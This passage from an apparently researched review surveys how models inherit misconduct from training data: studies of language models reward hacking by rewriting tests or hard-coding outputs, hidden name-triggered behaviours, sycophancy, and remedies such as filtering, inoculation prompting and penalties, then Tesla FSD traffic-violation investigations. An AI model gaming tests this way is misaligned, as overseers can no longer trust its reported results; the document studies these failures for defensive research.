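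The demonstrator was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and applied the usual filter, which keeps every attempt that passes the test. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2% involved cheating. The filter could not catch these because cheating here means passing the test without solving the problem. It removed only failed attempts, so it slightly raised the share of cheating.

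Fine-tuning on this data left the cheating rate near zero, but it made several models more likely to learn to cheat in the next stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model tries new problems and gets a reward whenever the test passes. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. When the other six first trained on o4-mini's attempts, several began cheating within about 100 steps. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheating peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

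The models also seem to have inherited a method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini cheating, almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat without demonstrations and changed the target instead. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests in HumanEval, a standard set of coding exercises, 3% cheated before any of this training and 38% did after it. These solutions copied expected outputs into the code, which the model had not practiced in the arithmetic task. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human raters ranged from moderate to substantial.

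### Removing the cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues then used their exact checker to remove the examples of cheating (fewer than 200, or about 1% of the data) and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Filtering would presumably not have helped the two models that learned to cheat on their own.

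A filter that missed some of the cheating examples would have helped some models more than others. In a further test, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of cheating. Llama 3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in every case, and a smaller share only delayed its rise to that level. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B leveled off at about 40% with the smallest share and at around half with the larger ones.

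Filtering also leaves little data to train on when most examples contain the misconduct. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built six datasets in which 95% of the responses show a wanted trait together with an unwanted one. In one, responses give historical background but also dangerous advice about extreme sports. Models trained on only the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait than models trained on a full-sized clean dataset. Repeating the clean examples to fill the whole training run helped, but in some of the six cases many of the model's responses were then too poor to score.

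Reweighting has had little testing in language-model fine-tuning. It ranked last for helpfulness when Hu and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods, but their settings made the reweighting weak. They scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used a temperature of 5, so a response one standard deviation above average counted only $e^{2/5}$, or about 1.5, times as much as a response one standard deviation below. With weights this similar, a violation would keep most of its influence.

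### Honest answers with dishonest reasoning

A filter can fail even when it checks for the right thing. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming exercises in which one of the tests was wrong, so only a rigged answer could pass them all. They added a system prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to rig the answer, and the model rigged its answer 28% of the time. They then drew ten answers to each exercise, kept only honest ones, and checked the result by hand. This left 146 examples, none of them rigged.

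Next, they fine-tuned the same model on these honest answers without the encouraging prompt. On new exercises of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data, cheating fell, as one would expect.

The likely explanation is that the training data included the reasoning the model writes before each answer. This reasoning contained an intention to pass the tests in 32% of the examples and an observation that a test was wrong in 20%. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction when the encouraging prompt is present, but training without that prompt teaches the model to think about the tests unprompted, which may make it cheat more often.

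Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often before training. But every model cheated more than when it was trained with the encouraging prompt included. The researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have tested the explanation most directly, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, the experiment shows that filtering has to take into account the whole example, including the reasoning and the prompt that produced it.

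### Traits hidden in clean-looking data

Harmful training data can pass screening because a model may learn a trait from examples that don't visibly show it. In one form of this, called subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, and a "student" that started from the same original model acquires the trait by training on that text.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make such examples more effective. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered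 in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names.

Longer training doesn't explain the change, because a student trained on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps still never answered in German. Training on 20 times as many lists from the German-speaking teacher produced at most 4% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from that teacher, and fell to zero when all the lists did.

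Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression, which works roughly like this. Suppose the student predicts the trait from two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael):

$$\text{trait}=a\times\text{task}+b\times\text{trigger}$$

The task and the trigger are both present in all of the teacher's lists, so any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 fit equally well. Training tends to put the weight on the task, so the trait doesn't appear when the student talks about something else. The clean lists have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so they push $a$ to 0. That leaves $b$ at 1, and the name alone is enough to trigger the German.

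The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then answered other questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users get modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

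A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone might therefore find nothing wrong with it. Filtering out most of a bad batch could in principle make the remaining examples more effective, although some minimum number of bad examples has to remain. All of this requires a marker found only in the bad examples. Ordinary misconduct, such as a programmer's shortcuts, often has no such marker, and the next remedy adds one deliberately.

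### Asking for the misconduct during training

Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on honest answers after removing a request for cheating from the prompts, and the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting instead adds a request for the misconduct to the training prompts, so that the model learns less misconduct from bad examples. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025; Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025).

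Suppose every answer in a coding dataset works only for the test it was given. The developer adds an instruction asking for this behavior, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", to every training prompt. The developer leaves the answers unchanged and fine-tunes the model on the modified data in the usual way. When the model is in use, the developer omits the instruction and may replace it with a request for a general solution.

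The idea is that if a model already cheats when told to, examples that pair an instruction to cheat with cheating match its existing behavior, so training on them should do little to change what it does by default. The examples still teach it to write valid Python and follow the exercise format.

Adding the instruction is a form of conditional training, like tagging pretraining text. The developer doesn't need a checker to sort the examples, since the same instruction can be added to all of them. But the developer must know what the misconduct is and be able to describe it.

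### What the first experiments found

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of misconduct. For the first, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on rigged solutions to short Python problems. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. When half of the examples were honest, this happened with all four prompts. Adding an irrelevant instruction, such as one about writing in lowercase, worked much worse.

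In the second dataset, training reviews of restaurants that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings and all others had low ones, which taught the model a false shortcut. The test reviews reversed this pattern. The best prompt described the pattern to the model and restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

In the third, a small model learned to solve arithmetic problems from conversations in which the user had always found the right answer, so it also learned to agree with users. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

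The fourth dataset held 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from a debating forum on Reddit. Four of the five training prompts that asked for abuse produced a less abusive model than the standard alternative, which is to train on unmodified prompts and ask for good behavior only when the model is in use. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the language model that judged them rated polite ones higher.

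Tan and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model. In one simple test, they trained it on solutions to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the solutions were in Spanish and half in French, and they added the instruction only to the Spanish half. The trained model answered in French, whereas when trained without the instruction, it used Spanish about 60% of the time.

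Their main experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility toward people. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this spread in three datasets.

The models still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they treat the insecure code as the skill to be learned and the wider hostility as the side effect. For anyone worried about inherited violations, the insecure code is the violation, so this result shows that inoculation can keep misconduct from spreading to other behavior. The coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues is better evidence that inoculation can remove the misconduct itself from normal use.

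### Choosing the prompt

If inoculation works because the model already misbehaves on request, prompts that draw out more misconduct before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let $t$ be the rate of misconduct in the training data, and $e$ the rate at which the untrained model misbehaves when the prompt asks it to. If a share $k$ of what the model learns carries over to ordinary prompts, then

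$$\text{change in misconduct under ordinary prompts}=k\,(t-e)$$

Suppose that every training example shows cheating, that before fine-tuning the model cheats 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when asked to, and that $k$ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the default rate by 95 percentage points. Fine-tuning with the request in the prompt would raise it by only 20, because the model already cheats 80% of the time with that prompt and has 20 points left to learn. A prompt that draws out more misconduct than the data contain should lower the default rate, and one of the team's small tests showed this.

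They checked the prediction by measuring $e$ for each candidate prompt and comparing it with the prompt's effect after training. The correlation was 0.57 for rigged code (in Mixtral), 0.57 for agreeing with users, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the false shortcut. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts. The correlations also include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between prompts that mention the misconduct and prompts that don't. The method is useful for discarding bad prompts but can't reliably identify the best one.

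It failed completely for Qwen-2-7B. None of the prompts made the untrained model rig its code, presumably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but some of the prompts still protected it well. The formula predicts no protection in that case unless $k$ is small, so some other factor must also contribute.

### When the wanted skill disappears too

One possible explanation is the mere presence of a fixed prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* finds that a model trained with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. In the formula, this makes $k$ small for everything, including the skill the developer wants. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the model learning less in general. Rephrasing the prompt between examples reduced the problem. Wichers and colleagues got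 weak results from irrelevant instructions, which suggests that the fixed prompt is only part of the explanation.

A prompt that draws out the unwanted trait can also draw out the wanted one, which leaves the model less of the wanted trait to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were empathetic and playful, with a prompt that asked only for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. The same method worked on responses that were playful and brief. If cheating answers are also the most concise, a prompt that asks for cheating might stop a model from learning to be concise.

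Stratified inoculation prompting, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced, addresses both problems with a small number of clean examples. The developer sets aside examples that almost certainly contain no misconduct, pairs them with varied ordinary prompts, and adds the request for misconduct to all the others. The developer then repeats the clean examples during training, so that 5% of the data makes up a quarter of the run. These examples directly train the model to keep using the wanted skill when nobody asks for misconduct.

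In all six datasets, stratified prompting produced less misconduct under ordinary prompts than plain inoculation did, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples under plain inoculation helped too, but less, so varying the prompts also contributed. A model trained on a full-sized clean dataset still misbehaved least on average across many kinds of prompts. Stratified prompting is thus a good substitute when the developer doesn't have enough clean data.

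Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that misconduct increased substantially when they put bad examples among the supposedly clean ones, but hardly changed when they put clean examples among the bad ones. A developer can therefore use a checker that flags any doubtful example. A clean example flagged by mistake stays in training, so the model still learns the skill from it, whereas a filter would discard it.

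### The misconduct returns on request

An inoculated model still learns the misconduct but associates it with a request, so other requests may also trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts about code security could still make an inoculated model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behavior. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general.

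Adding clean data can strengthen the connection between an inoculation prompt and misconduct. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt, and then asked it open-ended questions. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and didn't change under the normal one. The contrast between the two kinds of example trains the model to tie its behavior to the prompt, and stratified prompting relies on the same contrast.

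Africa and Holmes measured the extent of this in the coding task that Wichers and colleagues used. They trained three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on rigged solutions and compared stratified prompting with their own method. Their method replaces the English request with an invented word that users can't type, and also mixes in clean examples. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the share of rigged solutions, first under prompts that don't ask for them and then when a user types the English request or a close variant.

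| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Stratified prompting | Invented word | Untrained model, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% / 96.1% | 4.9% / 75.6% | 4.4% / 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemma | 98.5% / 97.5% | 5.3% / 80.1% | 5.4% / 73.7% | 96.9% |
| OLMo | 87.1% / 93.6% | 5.7% / 80.9% | 5.6% / 10.4% | 40.1% |

In normal use, both methods removed about 95% of the rigged solutions. The models wrote correct code for 60% to 67% of problems after stratified prompting and for 56% to 65% with the invented word. The comparison includes no model trained only on the clean examples, so some of this success may come from those examples rather than the labels.

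The stratified models rigged most of their solutions when asked to. Training roughly doubled this rate for Qwen and OLMo. With the invented word, they cheated no more than the untrained models did. Gemma's result is less informative because it rigged nearly everything on request even before training. How much this matters depends on who writes the prompts. A user who asks for rigged code has little reason to object to getting it, but an attacker who can add text to a company's system prompt could make the same request.

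The invented word also helped against emergent misalignment. When a user typed the English request, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified prompting, but at most 8% were after training with the invented word. (These ranges exclude cases where the untrained model already followed the request or no model misbehaved.) However, OLMo lost the wanted trait, and the invented word failed against two other kinds of misconduct, abuse and agreeing with users. Qwen still agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% after plain fine-tuning and 17.7% after stratified prompting.

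Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the request in English. The first replaced some of the bad responses under the request with clean ones, which weakened the misconduct roughly in proportion, with about half remaining at a replacement rate of 50%. The second added a password to the request, one that the company can strip from anything users type. Wrong passwords brought out much less misconduct than the right one, but Africa and Holmes tested the idea and found that variants of the password could bring the misconduct back.

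### Misconduct that a prompt can't produce

Inoculation prompting does little if the model won't misbehave on request before fine-tuning. A model that refuses to write hate speech will also refuse when given an inoculation prompt, so fine-tuning on examples of hate speech can still teach it to write them. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which they train on examples that show only the misconduct. They then attach this adapter to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the misconduct, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They remove the first adapter before release.

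In three tests with behavior that prompts couldn't reliably produce, including hate speech, the adapters suppressed the behavior well, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. The adapters also left fewer prompts that unexpectedly brought the misconduct back. Across all nine tests, the simplest version of the adapters suppressed misconduct strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two more elaborate versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed misconduct less and left more prompts that unexpectedly triggered it.

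Riché and colleagues say the wide margins of error leave the size of any average improvement uncertain. Africa and Holmes also tried the simplest version on dangerous sports advice, where it made the English request less effective in two of three models but erased the wanted trait.

### Inoculation under reinforcement learning

The evidence so far comes from fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so a prompt that asks for cheating also makes the model cheat more often. Riché and colleagues list this as a known drawback of the method. Africa and Holmes, citing a 2026 study by Wong and others, say the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

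In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, inoculation during reinforcement learning nearly eliminated cheating once the request to cheat was removed. But honest solutions fell sharply early in training and only partly recovered, so the model ended up worse at the task than a model trained with filtering.

Results from a commercial developer look better, but they measure how far misconduct spreads to other subjects. According to Riché and colleagues, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. The model may still cheat on its coding tasks as often as before. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's risk reports, write that the company used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against the spread of misconduct in Claude Mythos Preview.

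### Prohibitions and penalties

Khalifa and colleagues also tried two constraints, a prohibition and a penalty, on the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from o4-mini's cheating. For the prohibition, they added a written rule against changing the tests to every prompt during reinforcement learning. Cheating fell quickly, but the model also solved fewer problems honestly, about 40% with a mild version of the rule and none with a stricter version. This resembles over-refusal, in which a model trained to avoid harm also turns down harmless requests, but the task contains no harmful requests and so can't measure refusals directly.

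Penalties did much better. The model's reward for an attempt was

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it passed the test honestly}\\ 1-p & \text{if it passed by cheating}\\ 0 & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}$$

with a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three brought cheating below 20%, the larger ones more effectively, and honest solutions kept improving throughout training. The benefit carried over to other programming problems. As the penalty increased, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, and on a harder set of problems from 14% to 3%.

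Some cheating might survive under this formula because it can still earn more than an honest attempt. If the model has a probability $q$ of solving a problem honestly, an honest attempt earns $q$ on average and a successful cheat earns $1-p$. The cheat earns more on any problem that the model would solve honestly less than 75% of the time if $p=0.25$, or less than 25% of the time if $p=0.75$. The penalty thus deters cheating least on the hardest problems, where o4-mini had also cheated.

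A penalty of 1 would remove this incentive. Khalifa and colleagues set it aside because it amounts to rewarding only correct answers, which usually requires a resource-intensive check of every attempt. In their task, though, cheating always requires editing an off-limits file, so the simple file comparison they recommend for smaller penalties would be enough here too. Another solution would be a separate limit on the cheating rate, which would adjust the penalty automatically.

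Filtering preserved more of the model's ability than any penalty did. It also required only one check of a fixed dataset, whereas a penalty needs a working detector throughout training. But filtering acts only on demonstrations, so it could not have stopped the two models that learned to cheat without seeing anyone do it. Stopping them would have required a remedy that acts during reinforcement learning.

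## Case reports from cars on public roads

The evidence from public roads is mostly recalls, complaints, crash reports and videos, which were not collected to compare remedies. Tesla's record is the most useful for studying inherited violations because the company replaced hand-written driving rules with a network that imitates people, and its cars rolled through stop signs both before and after the change.

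### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its system for driving on ordinary streets under a human driver's supervision. The feature let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists seven conditions for using it. The driver had to turn the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

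After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature.

Engineers had written the conditions for rolling stops into the software. The cars had not learned the behavior from demonstrations, though it resembles a human habit, so removing rolling stops from a training set would have changed nothing. Because the violation was a separate feature, Tesla could switch it off without retraining anything.

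A larger recall, covering 362,758 vehicles, followed in February 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which FSD might break local traffic laws or customs: crossing on a yellow light about to turn red, stopping too briefly at stop signs, adjusting badly to changes in the speed limit, and driving straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall. The recalled software predates the switch to imitation, so similar violations by the newer system are not necessarily inherited from human drivers.

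### Training a network to stop

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD. Version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, whereas version 12 had learned from video of people driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk saying that the new version had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stop at stop signs. According to Musk, Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

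It is unclear whether the 0.5% refers to drivers or to approaches, or what Tesla counted as a stop. If a stop requires the wheels to be completely still behind the line, many careful drivers would count as violators.

If the figure refers to approaches, only 5 in 1,000 would be full stops, which makes the problem much harder than in the earlier example, where 10% were. A checker that missed 10% of the rolls would leave about 100 rolls and 5 stops, so a policy trained on the filtered data would still roll about 95% of the time. To bring rolling down to 1%, the checker could miss only about one roll in 19,700. Tesla's advantage is the size of its fleet. A million cars that each met one stop sign a day would record 5,000 full stops daily, so even a very strict filter could leave plenty of data.

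Musk's remark leaves the remedy unclear. Tesla could have kept only clips of full stops, which is filtering, or shown them to the network more often, which is reweighting. It could also have recorded new demonstrations or penalized the network for rolling stops. Filtering or reweighting seems most likely, because Tesla already selected its training videos. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which a Tesla engineer named Shroff explains that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labelers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

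A passenger might well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty intersection, so a filter based on such ratings could keep most of the rolling stops. That may be why stopping at stop signs needed special training.

The special training did not work every time. During the livestream, the car slowed for one stop sign, then drove over the painted line without stopping. This is the most convincing example of an inherited violation in Tesla's public record, because the car had evidently responded to the sign and Elluswamy had just said that nearly everybody rolls through. But we can't tell from one case how often the car rolled through stop signs, and we would need that rate with and without the special training to know how much the training helped. We also don't know what drawbacks the training had, such as rear-end collisions.

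Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that a federal study was examining whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs. Regulators may therefore not have decided to require cars to stop more strictly than people do.

### The investigation into traffic violations

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) puts the number of vehicles at 2,882,566 and lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports fall into three main groups, some of which overlap.

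| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Crash-order reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering or trying to enter on a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Tesla filed the crash reports under a federal order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The complaints are allegations. NHTSA itself said it had identified incidents in which FSD's commands led cars to break traffic laws, but opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a safety defect. It is mainly asking whether drivers get enough warning and time to intervene, which it could answer without learning whether FSD copied the behavior from people.

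In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) raised the number of complaints to 62 and asked Tesla for data that would help explain them. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and covers what the system perceived, whether that was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with FSD engaged.

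In January 2026 Tesla told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to review and could process about 300 a day, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for Tesla's account of its software changes to April 13. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated March 20, gave Tesla until April 17 to finish the crash timelines. The investigation still appears to be open, because no upgrade, recall or closure has come to light since then.

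### Would human drivers do the same?

Some details of the red-light crashes don't fit well with the idea that the cars learned to run red lights from human drivers, although people commonly do it. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the intersection, whereas people who run red lights usually don't stop first. Some complaints also allege that FSD failed to detect the signal correctly or showed the wrong color on its screen, which would be a perception error.

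A network could also learn from legal driving to stop at a red light and then go. Most US states let drivers turn right on red after a full stop, so recordings contain many cars that stop at a red light and then move. A network that failed to connect moving on red with turning right might drive straight ahead. It would be generalizing badly from legal demonstrations, which a filter for illegal driving would not remove.

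Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. The repetition suggests a local cause, such as a confusing arrangement of signals or an error in the map. The system may instead have learned the violation from human drivers, if they run that light unusually often. Counting how many drivers run it in a day would help to distinguish the two explanations.

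Human drivers seldom turn onto a road against wrong-way signs, so faulty perception or planning explains those reports better than imitation does. The cause is less clear when a car crosses a double yellow line, since people do this to get around obstacles. Going straight from a turn-only lane is a common human shortcut, and the software could well have learned it from human drivers. But the February 2023 recall covered much the same behavior in the older software, so imitation is not needed to explain it.

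NHTSA's other investigation of FSD concerns a suspected perception problem. The agency has been examining how well the system detects and responds to reduced visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It upgraded that case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of an investigation. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported in March 2026 that the traffic-violation investigation was also still open.

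Misperception may also explain an incident with a Tesla robotaxi in Austin. Fortune (2025) reported that the car tried to cross a railroad as a locomotive approached, and that the safety monitor on board had to stop it. The passenger said that the robotaxi "did not see that". But some people do try to beat trains, and the car could have learned to do the same from them. Data from the car would be better evidence than the passenger's impression.

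In other cases, too many details are missing to do more than guess at an explanation. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla's crash report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted key parts of the report, and the public record doesn't show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system. Slowing to walking speed and rolling through would suggest a copied habit, while not braking at all would suggest that the car missed the sign. The driver may also have pressed the accelerator. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem with redactions in three other cases.

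### Speeding near schools

The latest allegation is of speeding, one of the most plausible violations for a network to inherit. A petition that NHTSA received on September 23, 2026, claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none involving a crash. The petitioner's evidence is three videos from social media. NHTSA opened a file on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. It has until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny the petition, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). NHTSA has so far made no finding that the cars were speeding.

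If the videos are accurate, the speeding has at least three possible causes. The network may have copied drivers who speed past schools. It may instead have missed the sign or failed to detect that the lower limit was in force at that hour. A headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) refers to a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. The speeding could also be deliberate policy, because Tesla doesn't treat every posted limit as a maximum.

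Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, defends that policy. Tesla describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and asks regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European recordings in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic.

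We would expect that result from a network that had copied human speeding, but also from one designed to match traffic. Every recording in the sample already showed the car above the detected limit, so we can't use the study to estimate how often FSD speeds. Tesla's argument is also hard to apply to school zones, where the limit is lower because ordinary traffic would be too fast for children crossing the road.

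The car's exact speed would help narrow down the cause. Suppose the limit drops from 35 to 20 mph during school hours, and most drivers slow only to 28. A robotaxi that consistently drove at 28 would probably be copying people or following traffic, while one that stayed at 35 would more likely have missed the lower limit. Testing the car on an empty road would then show whether it speeds only when other cars are around.

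### Waymo and school buses

Claims Journal reported that NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 after cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, failed to slow fully or stop for school buses, and that the National Transportation Safety Board opened a similar one several months later. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so the cars could have learned the violation from human demonstrations. They could also have failed to detect the bus's flashing lights or extended stop sign, or misclassified the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle.

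An explicit rule check could stop a car from copying those drivers, but only if the car recognized the stopped bus. To compare Waymo's safeguards with Tesla's training, we would need to know whether Waymo's cars recognized the buses and how often each company's cars encountered a stopped bus.

### Why the counts don't give a violation rate

NHTSA's figures show four incidents among 1,000 robotaxis and 58 reports among 2.9 million other Teslas, which were supervised. The robotaxi rate per vehicle is about 200 times as high, but the two counts come from different kinds of reports, and a robotaxi may drive many more miles a day than a private car. The estimate of 1,000 robotaxis may be too high, because Lambert suspects that it includes some that aren't yet in service.

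Reports also miss most violations that end harmlessly. Owners have little reason to complain about a rolling stop, especially if they drive that way themselves. 58 reports would represent 5,800 violations if owners reported one in 100, or 5.8 million if they reported one in 100,000. In supervised cars, drivers prevent some violations by braking in time.

Tesla does publish collision rates, and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with supervised FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that these comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. They also measure the combined performance of the software and the person supervising it. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading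 and incomplete safety statistics. Even perfect collision figures wouldn't show how often the cars break traffic rules, since most rolling stops end without a crash.

Tesla's fleet could provide a much better test of inheritance. The same car models pass the same stop signs under human control and under FSD, so Tesla could compare how often human drivers and FSD roll through them, in similar traffic and with the same definition of a stop. If FSD rolled through mostly where people do, and did so less often after Tesla removed recordings of rolling stops from the training data and retrained it, that would be strong evidence that it had inherited the habit.
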